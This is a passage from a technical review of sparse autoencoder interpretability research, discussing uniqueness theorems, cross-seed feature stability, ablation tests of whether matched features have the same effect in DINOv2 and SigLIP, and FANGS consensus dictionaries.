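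Reconstruction isn't exact either. With 64 active features, the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to inexact reconstruction, but only if the error on every input is below a limit that depends on the dictionary.

The theorem requires far more data than is feasible to use. With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ inputs, while the largest training runs in these studies used about $10^{10}$ tokens. Hillar and Sommer's version for random data needs roughly the square root of that number of inputs, which is still more than $10^{180}$. These amounts are sufficient for uniqueness but may be far more than necessary, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution with less data, but it doesn't rule one out either.

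The spark condition is easier to meet. Garfinkle and Hillar note that almost every dictionary satisfies it when the dimension is at least $2k$, and GPT-2's 768 dimensions are well above 128. But nearly dependent directions can produce nearly identical outputs, so independence alone offers little protection when there is some error. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, which limits how much the decoder can stretch or shrink an activation list. They apply it only to combinations of features that occur in the data, and report that learned dictionaries approximately satisfy it.

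Song and colleagues suggest checking the spark condition by decoding a sparse list of activations, encoding the result and seeing whether the same list comes back. If it does for every $k$-sparse list, no two of these lists can have the same output. However, no SAE of the usual kind with more features than dimensions can pass this test exactly for $k \ge 2$. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active, the encoder must return the right activation for $i$ whatever the activation of $j$, so encoder row $i$ must be orthogonal to the decoder direction $d_j$. This must hold for every pair, which requires all the decoder directions to be linearly independent, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ linearly independent directions. The original list can therefore be recovered only approximately, and the proof gives no bound on the error it allows.

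Other theorems address the SAE's training loss directly, but they require very sparse data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every input that has an active feature has only one, provided no two true directions have a positive cosine. An SAE with 64 active features per token is far from that limit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes another recovery result, for an approximate loss that is valid only when features are sparse enough.

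### Too many features, or too few

Synthetic data let us check whether runs that agree have also found the true features. Song and colleagues generated random directions to serve as the true features, summed a few at a time, each scaled by a random activation, and trained SAEs on the results. In the table below, recovery is the MCC between learned and true directions, and agreement is the PW-MCC between two runs.

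| SAE | Learned features | True features | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Similar |
| Standard ReLU | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | Similar |
| TopK | 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the sizes matched, agreement rose and fell with recovery during training and ended at a similar value. The theorem would also predict the TopK result. With 16 features and $k = 3$, Hillar and Sommer's random version of the theorem guarantees a unique solution with 95% probability from 44,800 inputs, and the test used 50,000.

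The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is no better than chance. By calculation, two sets of 16 random directions in the data's 8 dimensions score about 0.6. The test may also have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. The true activations came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and 16 ReLU features cannot represent 16 directions with both signs. In their proof, Song and colleagues use a TopK encoder that keeps negative values. If the experiment used the same encoder, TopK had an advantage unrelated to how it selects features.

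With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the runs found nearly all the true features but agreed less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several learned features are about equally good versions of one true feature. Suppose there are two true features and each run learns four. Run A learns three copies of the first and one of the second, and run B does the reverse. Both runs have found both true features, but a one-to-one pairing has to match two of run A's copies of the first with run B's copies of the second. In the trained SAEs, well over 80 learned features had a high cosine similarity with their nearest true feature, which suggests many near-duplicates.

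Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Recovery counts only 80 of the 160 learned features, while agreement counts all of them. If the best 80 matched perfectly across runs and the other 80 had an average cosine of 0.54, agreement would be 0.77 with no ambiguity about the best 80. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers dictionaries that are too large, but for $k \ge 2$ only if they have fewer than twice the true number of features. Even then, it guarantees recovery of only some of the true features, at most 60 when 100 features are learned for 80 true ones.

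With 80 learned features and 800 true ones, both scores fall, and most of what remains is due to chance. A follow-up with the same numbers of features in 20 dimensions gave a recovery of 0.74 and an agreement of 0.62, while random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.53. If we rescale the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, both are only about 0.2. The recovery score also leaves out the 720 true features that have no learned partner.

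Runs can learn different features when the SAE has too few to represent every true feature separately. Suppose two perpendicular true features occur equally often and never together, and the SAE has one feature left for both. If its direction lies between them, at an angle $\theta$ to the first, it reconstructs a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the first one's squared length and $\sin^2\theta$ of the second's. These shares add up to 1, so the total error is the same for every angle. One run could learn the first true feature, another the second, and a third the direction halfway between. Garfinkle and Hillar use the halfway case to show why their theorem needs a limit on the error.

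If the first feature occurs with frequency $p$ and the second with a lower frequency $q$, the SAE reconstructs $p\cos^2\theta + q\sin^2\theta$, which is largest at $\theta = 0$. The loss is therefore lowest when the SAE learns the more common feature. When both features are rare, $p - q$ is tiny, so the loss is almost the same for every $\theta$. This would make rare features less reproducible even if every run found an equally good solution.

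Song and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by dividing 800 true features into ten groups of 80, with each input drawing on one group. A group's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. The SAE had only 80 features, and the number it learned from a group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 features, fewer than half of the 80 needed to represent it fully, and the least common, which occurs a tenth as often, gets about two.

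In a larger test with 400,000 true features in 50,000 groups, common features agreed better across runs than rare ones, and the trend was stronger for SAEs with 1,000 or 10,000 features than for those with 80 or 160. But the SAEs trained on only 100,000 examples, and at the frequencies Song and colleagues chose, about four fifths of the groups would appear less than once on average. This test therefore cannot show whether rare features agreed less because the SAEs had too little capacity or because they had too little data.

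### Runs can agree on the wrong features

If two runs closely recover a true feature, their learned directions must also be close to each other. When both directions have a cosine of 0.97 with the true one, their cosine with each other is at least $2(0.97)^2 - 1 = 0.88$. But two learned directions can be close to each other without being close to a true feature, because both runs can learn the same wrong direction.

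Feature absorption can make runs agree on a direction that differs from the true one. If the sparsity penalty leads every run to learn the same combined direction for a narrow property, the runs agree perfectly, even though the cosine between the combined and true directions was only 0.71 in the earlier example.

A poor choice of sparsity can distort the whole dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on synthetic data in which 11 correlated features are active on average. An SAE with 11 active features learned the true directions exactly. With 5, every learned feature mixed true features that tend to occur together. With 18, the SAE also mixed features, but it learned many correctly. The mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so different runs could well converge on the same mixtures.

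Song and colleagues also found that setting $k$ too low harms recovery more than setting it too high. In their test, 8 of 40 true features were active in an 8-dimensional space, and recovery peaked at $k = 8$. The uniqueness theorem does not apply there, since any 8 independent directions can reproduce any input in 8 dimensions. They recommend training with several values of $k$ and looking for high agreement, but warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean the runs miss the same features. Agreement was lower than recovery in their tests with unequal sizes, and they call agreement a practical lower bound on recovery, though the bound fails when runs share an error.

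When the dictionary is about the right size, low agreement between runs is therefore more informative than high agreement, because it shows that at least one run has not recovered the true features. High agreement shows that the data and training procedure lead to similar features each time, but those features could still be mixtures of the true ones. Training with a different sparsity $k$ could help to test this, since mixtures should change as $k$ changes.

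### Several bases for one subspace

Runs disagree partly because many sets of directions can span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test whether this could make features unstable. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features.

Across seeds, SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary fails the spark condition for every $k \ge 2$. Even so, the features learned for the plane spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

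Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though. If a run learned four features spaced 90 degrees apart in the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, which is a cosine of at least about 0.71. At the usual threshold of 0.7, every direction would have a match. A reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that many learned features lie partly outside the plane or cluster in one part of it. Gerasimov and colleagues allow for mixtures as well as rotations.

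They also found that the SAE's errors contain information about the missing features. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions in the plane than the SAE's own features were. The method requires knowing how many such features exist, and putting the new directions into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

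On GPT-2, the evidence for a shared subspace is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable features, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which their directions are spread. It was 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also described another run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did.

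Gerasimov and colleagues found similar evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applying it to another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of features it labels unstable that are unstable, was about 0.7 in both runs. Labelling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to come from the same region in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

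That region has 450 to 500 effective dimensions. Rotation is a more plausible explanation here than in the plane, because rotated directions in hundreds of dimensions would rarely reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 with each other. The region's size also makes overlap between runs less surprising. Some of the overlap could come from the activations, which vary most along the same directions whatever the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support basis ambiguity as one mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable feature.

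### How much the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction in one test and unstable features in another, and measured the effect. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. At the average firing rates, this takes away about 1.6 times as many activations as removing the stable features. Removing the unstable features still lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The language model's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers fed it the altered reconstructions.

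The loss barely constrains features that contribute little to the reconstruction. Changing the direction of such a feature hardly affects the error, so different runs can learn different directions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little. Instability fell, but the SAEs explained much less of the variance.

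Some unstable features may be important even though their average effect is small. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 could matter a great deal on that token but hardly change the total squared error. The removal tests used randomly chosen features and averaged the effects over ordinary text, so they would not detect such a case.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

The theorem also assumes that the true features are separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are instead curved surfaces, on which nearby points have similar meanings. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found a loop for the days of the week and curved shapes for colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved the activations from one day's point to the next, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model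 appears to use these shapes.

An SAE can represent such a surface in different ways. A small group of features can span the subspace that contains it, with the same features active everywhere on the surface, or each feature can cover one patch, like a tile. Bhalla and colleagues also describe a mixture, which they call dilution, in which many overlapping features are active and no small group is enough to represent the surface.

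Five types of SAE trained on Llama showed dilution: reconstructing a surface took many more features than the dimensions it occupies. When the inputs were years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that tracked the decade. On synthetic surfaces, the result depended on sparsity. Small groups of features worked best when about four features were active per input, and more active features led to dilution.

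Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between seeds, since there are many equally good ways to choose a basis or lay out the tiles. Their experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds, so they don't test this hypothesis.

Comparing decoder directions could miss this kind of disagreement. Suppose a continuous quantity such as hue forms a circle, and each of two runs covers it with seven equal tiles. If one run's tiles are shifted by half a tile, each feature is about 26 degrees from its nearest counterpart, with a cosine of 0.90, so every feature would count as matched. But each tile overlaps only half of its counterpart, so the Jaccard similarity of the firing sets is one third. The runs would look almost the same by PW-MCC but quite different by the Jaccard version of FARO loss.

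Decoder directions are also unreliable for identifying which features belong to the same surface. Bhalla and colleagues tried to group nine features by whether they represented colours, days or temperatures. Measures based on which features fire together separated the groups, but decoder cosine similarity did not. Comparing whole groups across runs would therefore need activations as well as directions.

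### Similar performance with less data

The features an SAE learns aren't necessarily settled when more training data stops improving its performance. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. On this scale, 0% is the performance with those activations set to zero and 100% is the original model's performance. The score for how well automatic explanations predict when a feature fires was 0.70 after 5 million tokens and 0.71 after 500 million. This SAE had about 1,300 to 1,400 active features per token, which makes good reconstruction easier.

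SAEs trained on few tokens also scored close to the reference on several other measures, including how well a single feature identifies a concept. Scores on some tests of editing the model's behaviour varied more, but they did not improve steadily with more data. The fraction of features shared with the reference did improve steadily, rising between 5 and 50 million tokens from 2% to 29% for BatchTopK SAEs and from 28% to 47% for ReLU SAEs. An SAE can therefore perform about as well as the reference on many tests even when most of its features fail a strict matching test.

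It isn't clear how much of this comes from the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that all budgets used the same number of optimisation steps, but also that each run used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. If the second is right, the smallest run made about 2,400 updates and the reference run about 244,000, so the smaller runs might have learned different features because they stopped early.

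Their theoretical analysis explains why more data may not be enough to make runs learn the same features. They prove that as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features up to reordering. More data brings the measured loss closer to its true average, but if two dictionaries have the same average loss, no amount of data will favour one over the other.

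## Do matched features do the same thing in the model?

A researcher who removes a feature to change a model's behaviour may want to repeat the edit with an SAE trained from another seed. The matched feature is useful for this only if removing it changes the output in the same way. In the most direct test so far, on two image models, 12% to 70% of matched pairs met this condition, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE.

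### The same directions on the wrong inputs

Suppose an SAE has two features with decoder directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and each feature's encoder row equals its direction. On the input $(3,0)$, feature 1 has an activation of 3, so removing it subtracts $(3,0)$. Now suppose a second SAE has the same decoder but with the two encoder rows swapped. Its feature 1 still has the direction $(1,0)$, but it responds to the second coordinate. On the input $(3,0)$ it doesn't fire, so removing it changes nothing.

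Li shuffled the encoder rows of trained SAEs without changing the decoder directions. Matching by decoder direction then pairs each feature with its own copy at a cosine of exactly 1, so PW-MCC and the mean maximum cosine are both perfect. Li tested 640 of these pairs in each of three experimental settings, and removing the copy never had nearly the same effect as removing the original.

FARO loss doesn't detect the problem either. The copy has the same firing sets as the original, attached to different directions, so the loss between the two SAEs is zero. The mismatch shows up only when a single pairing must fit both the directions and the inputs. Paulo and Belrose's shared fraction checks for this by comparing the decoder pairing with the encoder pairing. Here the two pairings differ on every feature, so the shared fraction is zero.

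### Removing a feature, then its match

Li's main experiment used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which split an image into patches and refine a vector for each patch over twelve layers. In each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds on 4,000 photographs, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched each sampled feature to one in each of the other four SAEs by decoder cosine similarity, giving $5 \times 128 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ pairs per setting.

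Removing feature $i$ changes the output by some amount $\delta_i$, and removing its match $j$ changes it by $\delta_j'$. The output error compares the two changes, summed over 500 images that played no part in training:

$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \|\delta_j' - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2} .$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half as large as the first change. A match that has no effect has an error of 1, and one that changes the output in the right direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25. The two changes in any passing pair are therefore at most 30 degrees apart, and the second is between 0.5 and 1.5 times as large as the first.

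The bound of 0.25 is a choice, so the table also gives the results for a stricter and a looser one.

| Setting | Active features per token | Pass at 0.1 | Pass at 0.25 | Pass at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 7.5% | 12% (304 pairs) | 16% |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 34% | 41% (1,057 pairs) | 46% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 61% | 70% (1,790 pairs) | 75% |

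On 500 further images the counts at 0.25 were 316, 1,045 and 1,783, so the choice of photographs matters little.

Li designed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Compared with that setting, halving the number of features raised the pass rate to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The effect of width agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs share fewer features.

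Most of the layer 6 pairs were poor matches to begin with, though the six layers after the edit could also magnify small differences between two features. Only 512 of the layer 6 pairs had decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, compared with 1,338 for SigLIP and 2,016 for DINOv2 layer 11. Of these closer pairs, 59%, 79% and 89% passed, respectively, and no other pair passed in any of the three settings. Having both cosines above 0.7 is nearly what Paulo and Belrose require of a shared feature. In these settings, it was necessary for two features to have the same effect, but not sufficient.

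Most of the passing pairs also came from features that passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. There were 50, 211 and 368 such features among the 640 sampled in each setting, and they account for 66% to 82% of passing pairs. This fits the pattern on GPT-2, where many features recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

These rates may not hold for language models. The SAEs also trained on only about a million different image tokens, repeated 80 to 100 times, and more varied data might have produced better matches.

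### Pairs that should fail

A high pass rate would mean little if removing any feature changed the output in much the same way. To check this, Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, so that each feature was paired with another feature's partner. None of the 1,536 shuffled pairs in each setting passed. When the same features had their correct partners, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs passed in the three settings.

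Another control replaced the second SAE with one whose encoder was trained but whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This control is easy to beat because random directions are almost never close enough to a trained one.

The strictest control used SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 11, and none did for SigLIP. Li did not train these SAEs for layer 6. SAEs that learn only from the covariance therefore almost never produce a feature that can replace a real one.

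### Replacing one feature with several

Some matches might fail because the feature has split into several in the other run, so Li tried two ways of combining features into a replacement. Greedy selection adds features from the second SAE one at a time, up to a maximum of eight, each at its normal strength. Each step adds the feature that brings the total closest to the original feature's contribution. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, using least squares with a penalty on large weights.

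| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy, up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression, all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Greedy selection passed at most five more pairs. If clean splits were common, it would have found the parts and passed many more. Even ridge regression passed only 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544 pairs in which either cosine was 0.7 or lower.

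Neither method can correct for a split in the other direction. Suppose the first SAE has two features for words starting with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase, and the second SAE has a single feature for both. Removing the single feature affects tokens of both cases, and no weight on it can limit the effect to one case. If both cases are equally common, the best weight is one half, which still leaves an error of 0.5 at the layer.

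Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 occupy similar subspaces across seeds. A shared subspace is not enough for editing, though, because the second SAE's features must also combine to the right vector on each token. In Li's regression, a fixed weighted sum of those features almost never produced that vector for poorly matched pairs.

### Predicting the result at the layer

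Running the later layers for every removal is slow, so it would help to predict the outcome from the features' contributions. The layer error from the start of the report compares these directly. Summed over tokens, the squared difference between the two contributions is $\sum f_i^2 + \sum f_j'^2 - 2c \sum f_i f_j'$, and dividing by $\sum f_i^2$ gives

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

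With the same bound of 0.25, a pair can fail despite a decoder cosine of 0.95.

| Decoder cosine $c$ | Activation cosine $\rho$ | Relative strength $r$ | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

In the second row the activations differ slightly, and in the third the match fires on the right tokens but 40% too strongly. The last row shows the lowest error possible with a decoder cosine of 0.7. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Passing therefore requires $c\rho \ge 0.87$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual matching threshold, falls well short even if its two features fire in perfect proportion.

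Li compared two ways of predicting which pairs would pass. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Both thresholds were fitted on the fourth setting. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. The table shows the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs for each rule and for a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome.

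| Wrong predictions | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 304 | 1,057 | 770 |
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Cosine rule, further images | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Layer rule, further images | 42 | 27 | 27 |

The cosine rule is wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs on the first images. The layer rule is wrong for at most 1.3% on those images and at most 1.6% on the further images. These overall rates understate the problem at layer 6, where few pairs pass and the cosine rule missed 53 of the 304 that did. Most of the cosine rule's mistakes are of this kind, so a researcher using it is more likely to lose a usable match than to accept a bad one.

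Li chose the removal test, its bound, the random-decoder and Gaussian controls and the cosine rule before measuring the three settings. Li added the layer rule, the shuffled matches and the alternative bounds after seeing the results. The layer rule's advantage is still fairly convincing, because it held up on a new sample of 128 features per SAE, with 32 to 38 wrong predictions against 58 to 63.

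In one comparison planned in advance, Li expected the removal test's results on two halves of the images to agree with each other clearly better than they agreed with the cosine rule. The gap exceeded the required size in only one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on the further images. So for judging a large batch of pairs, two strict cosine thresholds work nearly as well as running the model.

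Most of the predictive information seems to be in the activations. On the further images, a rule using only $\rho$ made 41, 57 and 45 mistakes, while the cosine rule made 65, 56 and 81. However, Li had already matched all these pairs by decoder direction, so the comparison can't show that direction is unimportant.

Li also planned to test whether passing features keep the same meaning, and tried to name features by the kind of object they fire on. In every setting, more than nine in ten features got no name, so whether passing features keep the same meaning remains unknown.

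### What later layers can change

Agreement at the layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output. Suvorikova and colleagues work out the case in which the later layers act as a fixed matrix $J$, a reasonable approximation for small edits if $J$ varies little between inputs. The cosine between the effects of two features is then

$$\rho \cdot \cos(J d_i,\, J d_j') .$$

The activation cosine is an upper bound on how similar the two features' effects can be. That similarity can be higher or lower than the decoder cosine, because $J$ can bring distant directions together or move close ones apart.

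In one of their constructions, two directions share a large component that the later layers ignore and differ only in a small component that the later layers use. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The directions are $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, scaled to length one, and their cosine is 0.98. If the activations are identical, the layer error is 0.04, which passes easily. But if $J$ removes $u$, the two directions have exactly opposite effects on the output, and the output error is 4.

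Li found a much milder case in trained SAEs. The layer rule and the removal test disagreed about eight pairs on every half of both image sets. On 250 new images, they still clearly disagreed about only one of these pairs, which had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. Calculated from these errors and the sizes of the two effects, the angle between the effects grew from about 23 degrees at the layer to 38 degrees at the output, although only one layer and a final normalisation lay between. Such cases appear to be rare, but a researcher using the layer rule would wrongly accept this pair.

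### Language models

There is less direct evidence for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous manuscript, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, under review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They say it compares cosine and optimal-transport matching by measuring the effects of ablating matched features and of substituting one for the other, but they give no results from it. Their own removal tests on GPT-2 compared stable with unstable features inside one SAE. Those tests show how much each group matters, but not whether a feature and its match do the same thing.

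Substitution tests need a sensitive measure. When Cao and colleagues ran one across layers, the average prediction error differed little between two matching methods. Comparing the change in output for each feature, as Li does, would reveal more.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested SAEs on a small synthetic network that represents 22 known features in 8 dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a poorly trained SAE, this was true of 17 of the 22, including some with cosines near 1.

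One cause is that the score ignores the sign of the cosine. The synthetic network stores some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. An SAE feature whose decoder direction matches one of the pair therefore also matches the other, but it fires for only one of them. PW-MCC also takes absolute values, so it could count two opposite features as a perfect match. In the poorly trained SAE, other features could also push the matched feature out of the top $k$. Some features that never fired could still be useful for steering, because adding their direction with the right sign had a strong and specific effect.

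Bal then looked for 83 hand-written concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven had a good enough match, and one of those matches never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a rate. A few decoder directions were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so nearest-neighbour matching can mislead when no close match exists.

Features that fire on the same token can also differ in how much they affect the model's output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six language models, focusing on those that fire on a single token. Removing one usually lowered the model's score for that token. But for SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time, while the models depended more on features from Gemma Scope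 and BatchTopK SAEs. These SAEs differ in much more than their seed, so the result shows only that features with the same label can have different roles in the model.

A feature can also recur across seeds without affecting the behaviour under study. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics, using crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models at once. The features specific to one version reappeared across seeds, but removing them affected the mathematics task no more specifically than a random change of the same size, at least in a test with 100 paired ablations. This is consistent with Li's results, because two matched features can have the same effect on the output even if that effect is irrelevant to a given task.

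### Layer error as a pairing cost

Layer error is an attractive cost for an assignment distance because it combines direction, firing and strength. It must first be changed, however, because it depends on the order in which the two features are compared. If two features differ only in that the second is 1.6 times as strong, the error is 0.36 in one order and 0.14 in the other, so whether the pair passes depends on the order.

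Leaving out the division fixes this. Let $E_i = \sum f_i^2$ be the energy of feature $i$ over the chosen tokens and $E_j'$ that of feature $j$ in the other run. The distance between their contributions is

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{E_i + E_j' - 2c_{ij} \sum f_i f_j'} .$$

This is a Euclidean distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality and the proof for Jaccard distance applies here too. The smallest total distance over all one-to-one pairings, with empty features as padding, is therefore a metric between SAEs. It is zero only if every live feature has a partner that adds the same vector on every token. Unlike PW-MCC and FARO loss, it would distinguish an SAE from a copy with shuffled encoder rows.

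FARO's loss for a pair of features, with equal penalties, is the special case of $D_{ij}^2$ in which every activation is 0 or 1 and we ignore direction by setting $c = 1$. It counts the tokens on which exactly one of the two features fires. With real directions, $c$ can be negative. Pairing two features that fire together then adds more to the total of $D_{ij}^2$ than leaving both unmatched, so the total can depend on how many empty features we add. Taking the square root for each pair avoids this.

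Strong features dominate the total, much as frequent ones dominate FARO loss. Scaling every contribution to length one would give all live features equal weight and simplify the cost to $\sqrt{2 - 2c\rho}$, but would hide differences in strength.

Li's replacement tests suggest that this cost would change the score more than it would change which features are paired. In the fourth setting, choosing the single feature with the closest contribution gave the same pass rate as matching by decoder direction, 40.5%. But for at least 76% of pairs at DINOv2 layer 6, 42% for SigLIP and 18% at DINOv2 layer 11, no feature in the second SAE came closer to the first feature's contribution than a contribution of zero would. Decoder matching still gives each of these features a partner and includes the pair's cosine in the average.

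The cost table takes fairly little compute, since it needs only the decoder cosines and the sums $\sum f_i f_j'$, which are zero for features that never fire together. A cost based on output effects would be closer to what someone editing the model cares about. Suvorikova and colleagues' transport method allows such a cost, though their experiments use activation cosines. But storing the effects of all 6,144 features in one of Li's DINOv2 SAEs on 500 images would take about 2.4 terabytes. Li's timings are another reason to use the later layers only for the final check. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error added 0.01 seconds per pair, while the removal test added about 1.08 seconds.

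## Can matched runs be combined into one agreed dictionary?

Dahl and colleagues developed the FARO loss to reduce thousands of sampled feature allocations to one estimate, the allocation with the lowest average loss over the samples. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar with SAEs, building a dictionary from the features that recur most often across seeds. Such a dictionary shows which features a training method tends to produce repeatedly, and these may differ from what the language model represents.

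### How FANGS finds a consensus

Before FANGS, statisticians usually picked the best of the samples, but the sampler may never have visited the best allocation. For example, suppose three samples with one feature each are $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,2,4\}$ and $\{1,2,5\}$. With equal penalties, each has a loss of 2 against each of the other two and 0 against itself, so its average loss is 1.33. The allocation $\{1,2\}$ isn't one of the samples, but it has a lower average loss because its loss against each of them is 1.

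FANGS, short for "feature allocation neighborhood-based greedy search", can find such an allocation. With the default settings in Dahl and colleagues' paper, it works as follows:

1. Pad every sample with empty columns until all have as many as the largest.
2. Pick 16 samples at random as baselines.
3. For each baseline, reorder the columns of every other sample to fit it as closely as possible. Each reordering is a linear assignment problem.
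4. Average the aligned matrices entry by entry. Each entry is now the share of samples in which that item has that feature.
5. Set entries above $a/2$ to 1 and the rest to 0, then delete any empty columns. Here $a$ is the penalty for an entry that the estimate has and a sample lacks, so equal penalties give a majority vote.
6. Calculate the average FARO loss of the 16 resulting estimates and keep the best four.
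7. In each of these four, flip a randomly chosen entry and keep the change if the average loss falls. Repeat this 1,000 times, then return the best of the four.

Steps 3 to 5 never produce an estimate worse than the baseline. With the columns held in their aligned order, the cut-off sets every entry to the value with the lower cost, so the average cost cannot rise. Reordering the columns to fit the new estimate can lower the cost but not raise it. The flips in step 7 are still useful because the cut-off is optimal only for the alignment with the baseline.

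On the Alzheimer's samples, FANGS found an estimate with an average loss of 138.94, compared with 158.84 for the best sample. It took 32 seconds, while finding the best sample took 151 seconds. FANGS also found a lower loss on four smaller sets of samples, by 1% to 16%, though it was slower on two of them. The Alzheimer's estimate contains only 338 ones, so the samples still differ a great deal from the best summary found, by 139 entries on average.

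### From posterior samples to seeds

Nobody appears to have run FANGS on SAEs, but most of its steps would apply to them. The samples would be the firing matrices of SAEs trained with different seeds, all run on the same tokens. After alignment and averaging, each entry would be the share of runs in which a feature or its partner fires on a given token.

This average resembles the reappearance probability, the share of other seeds in which a feature has a counterpart. If a feature fires on the same tokens in 40% of runs and has no counterpart in the others, its average on those tokens is about 0.4. A majority vote would delete it, but a cut-off of 0.3 would keep it. $a/2$ therefore acts as a minimum reappearance rate, and the 0.95 that Gerasimov and colleagues require of a stable feature corresponds to $a = 1.9$. Unlike the reappearance probability, the average also shows which of a feature's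 tokens the runs agree on.

A feature missing from the baseline can disappear from the consensus even if every other run has it. The assignment has to pair each copy with a leftover baseline feature, and if the copies end up in different columns, those columns might all fall below the cut-off. Trying several baselines reduces this risk.

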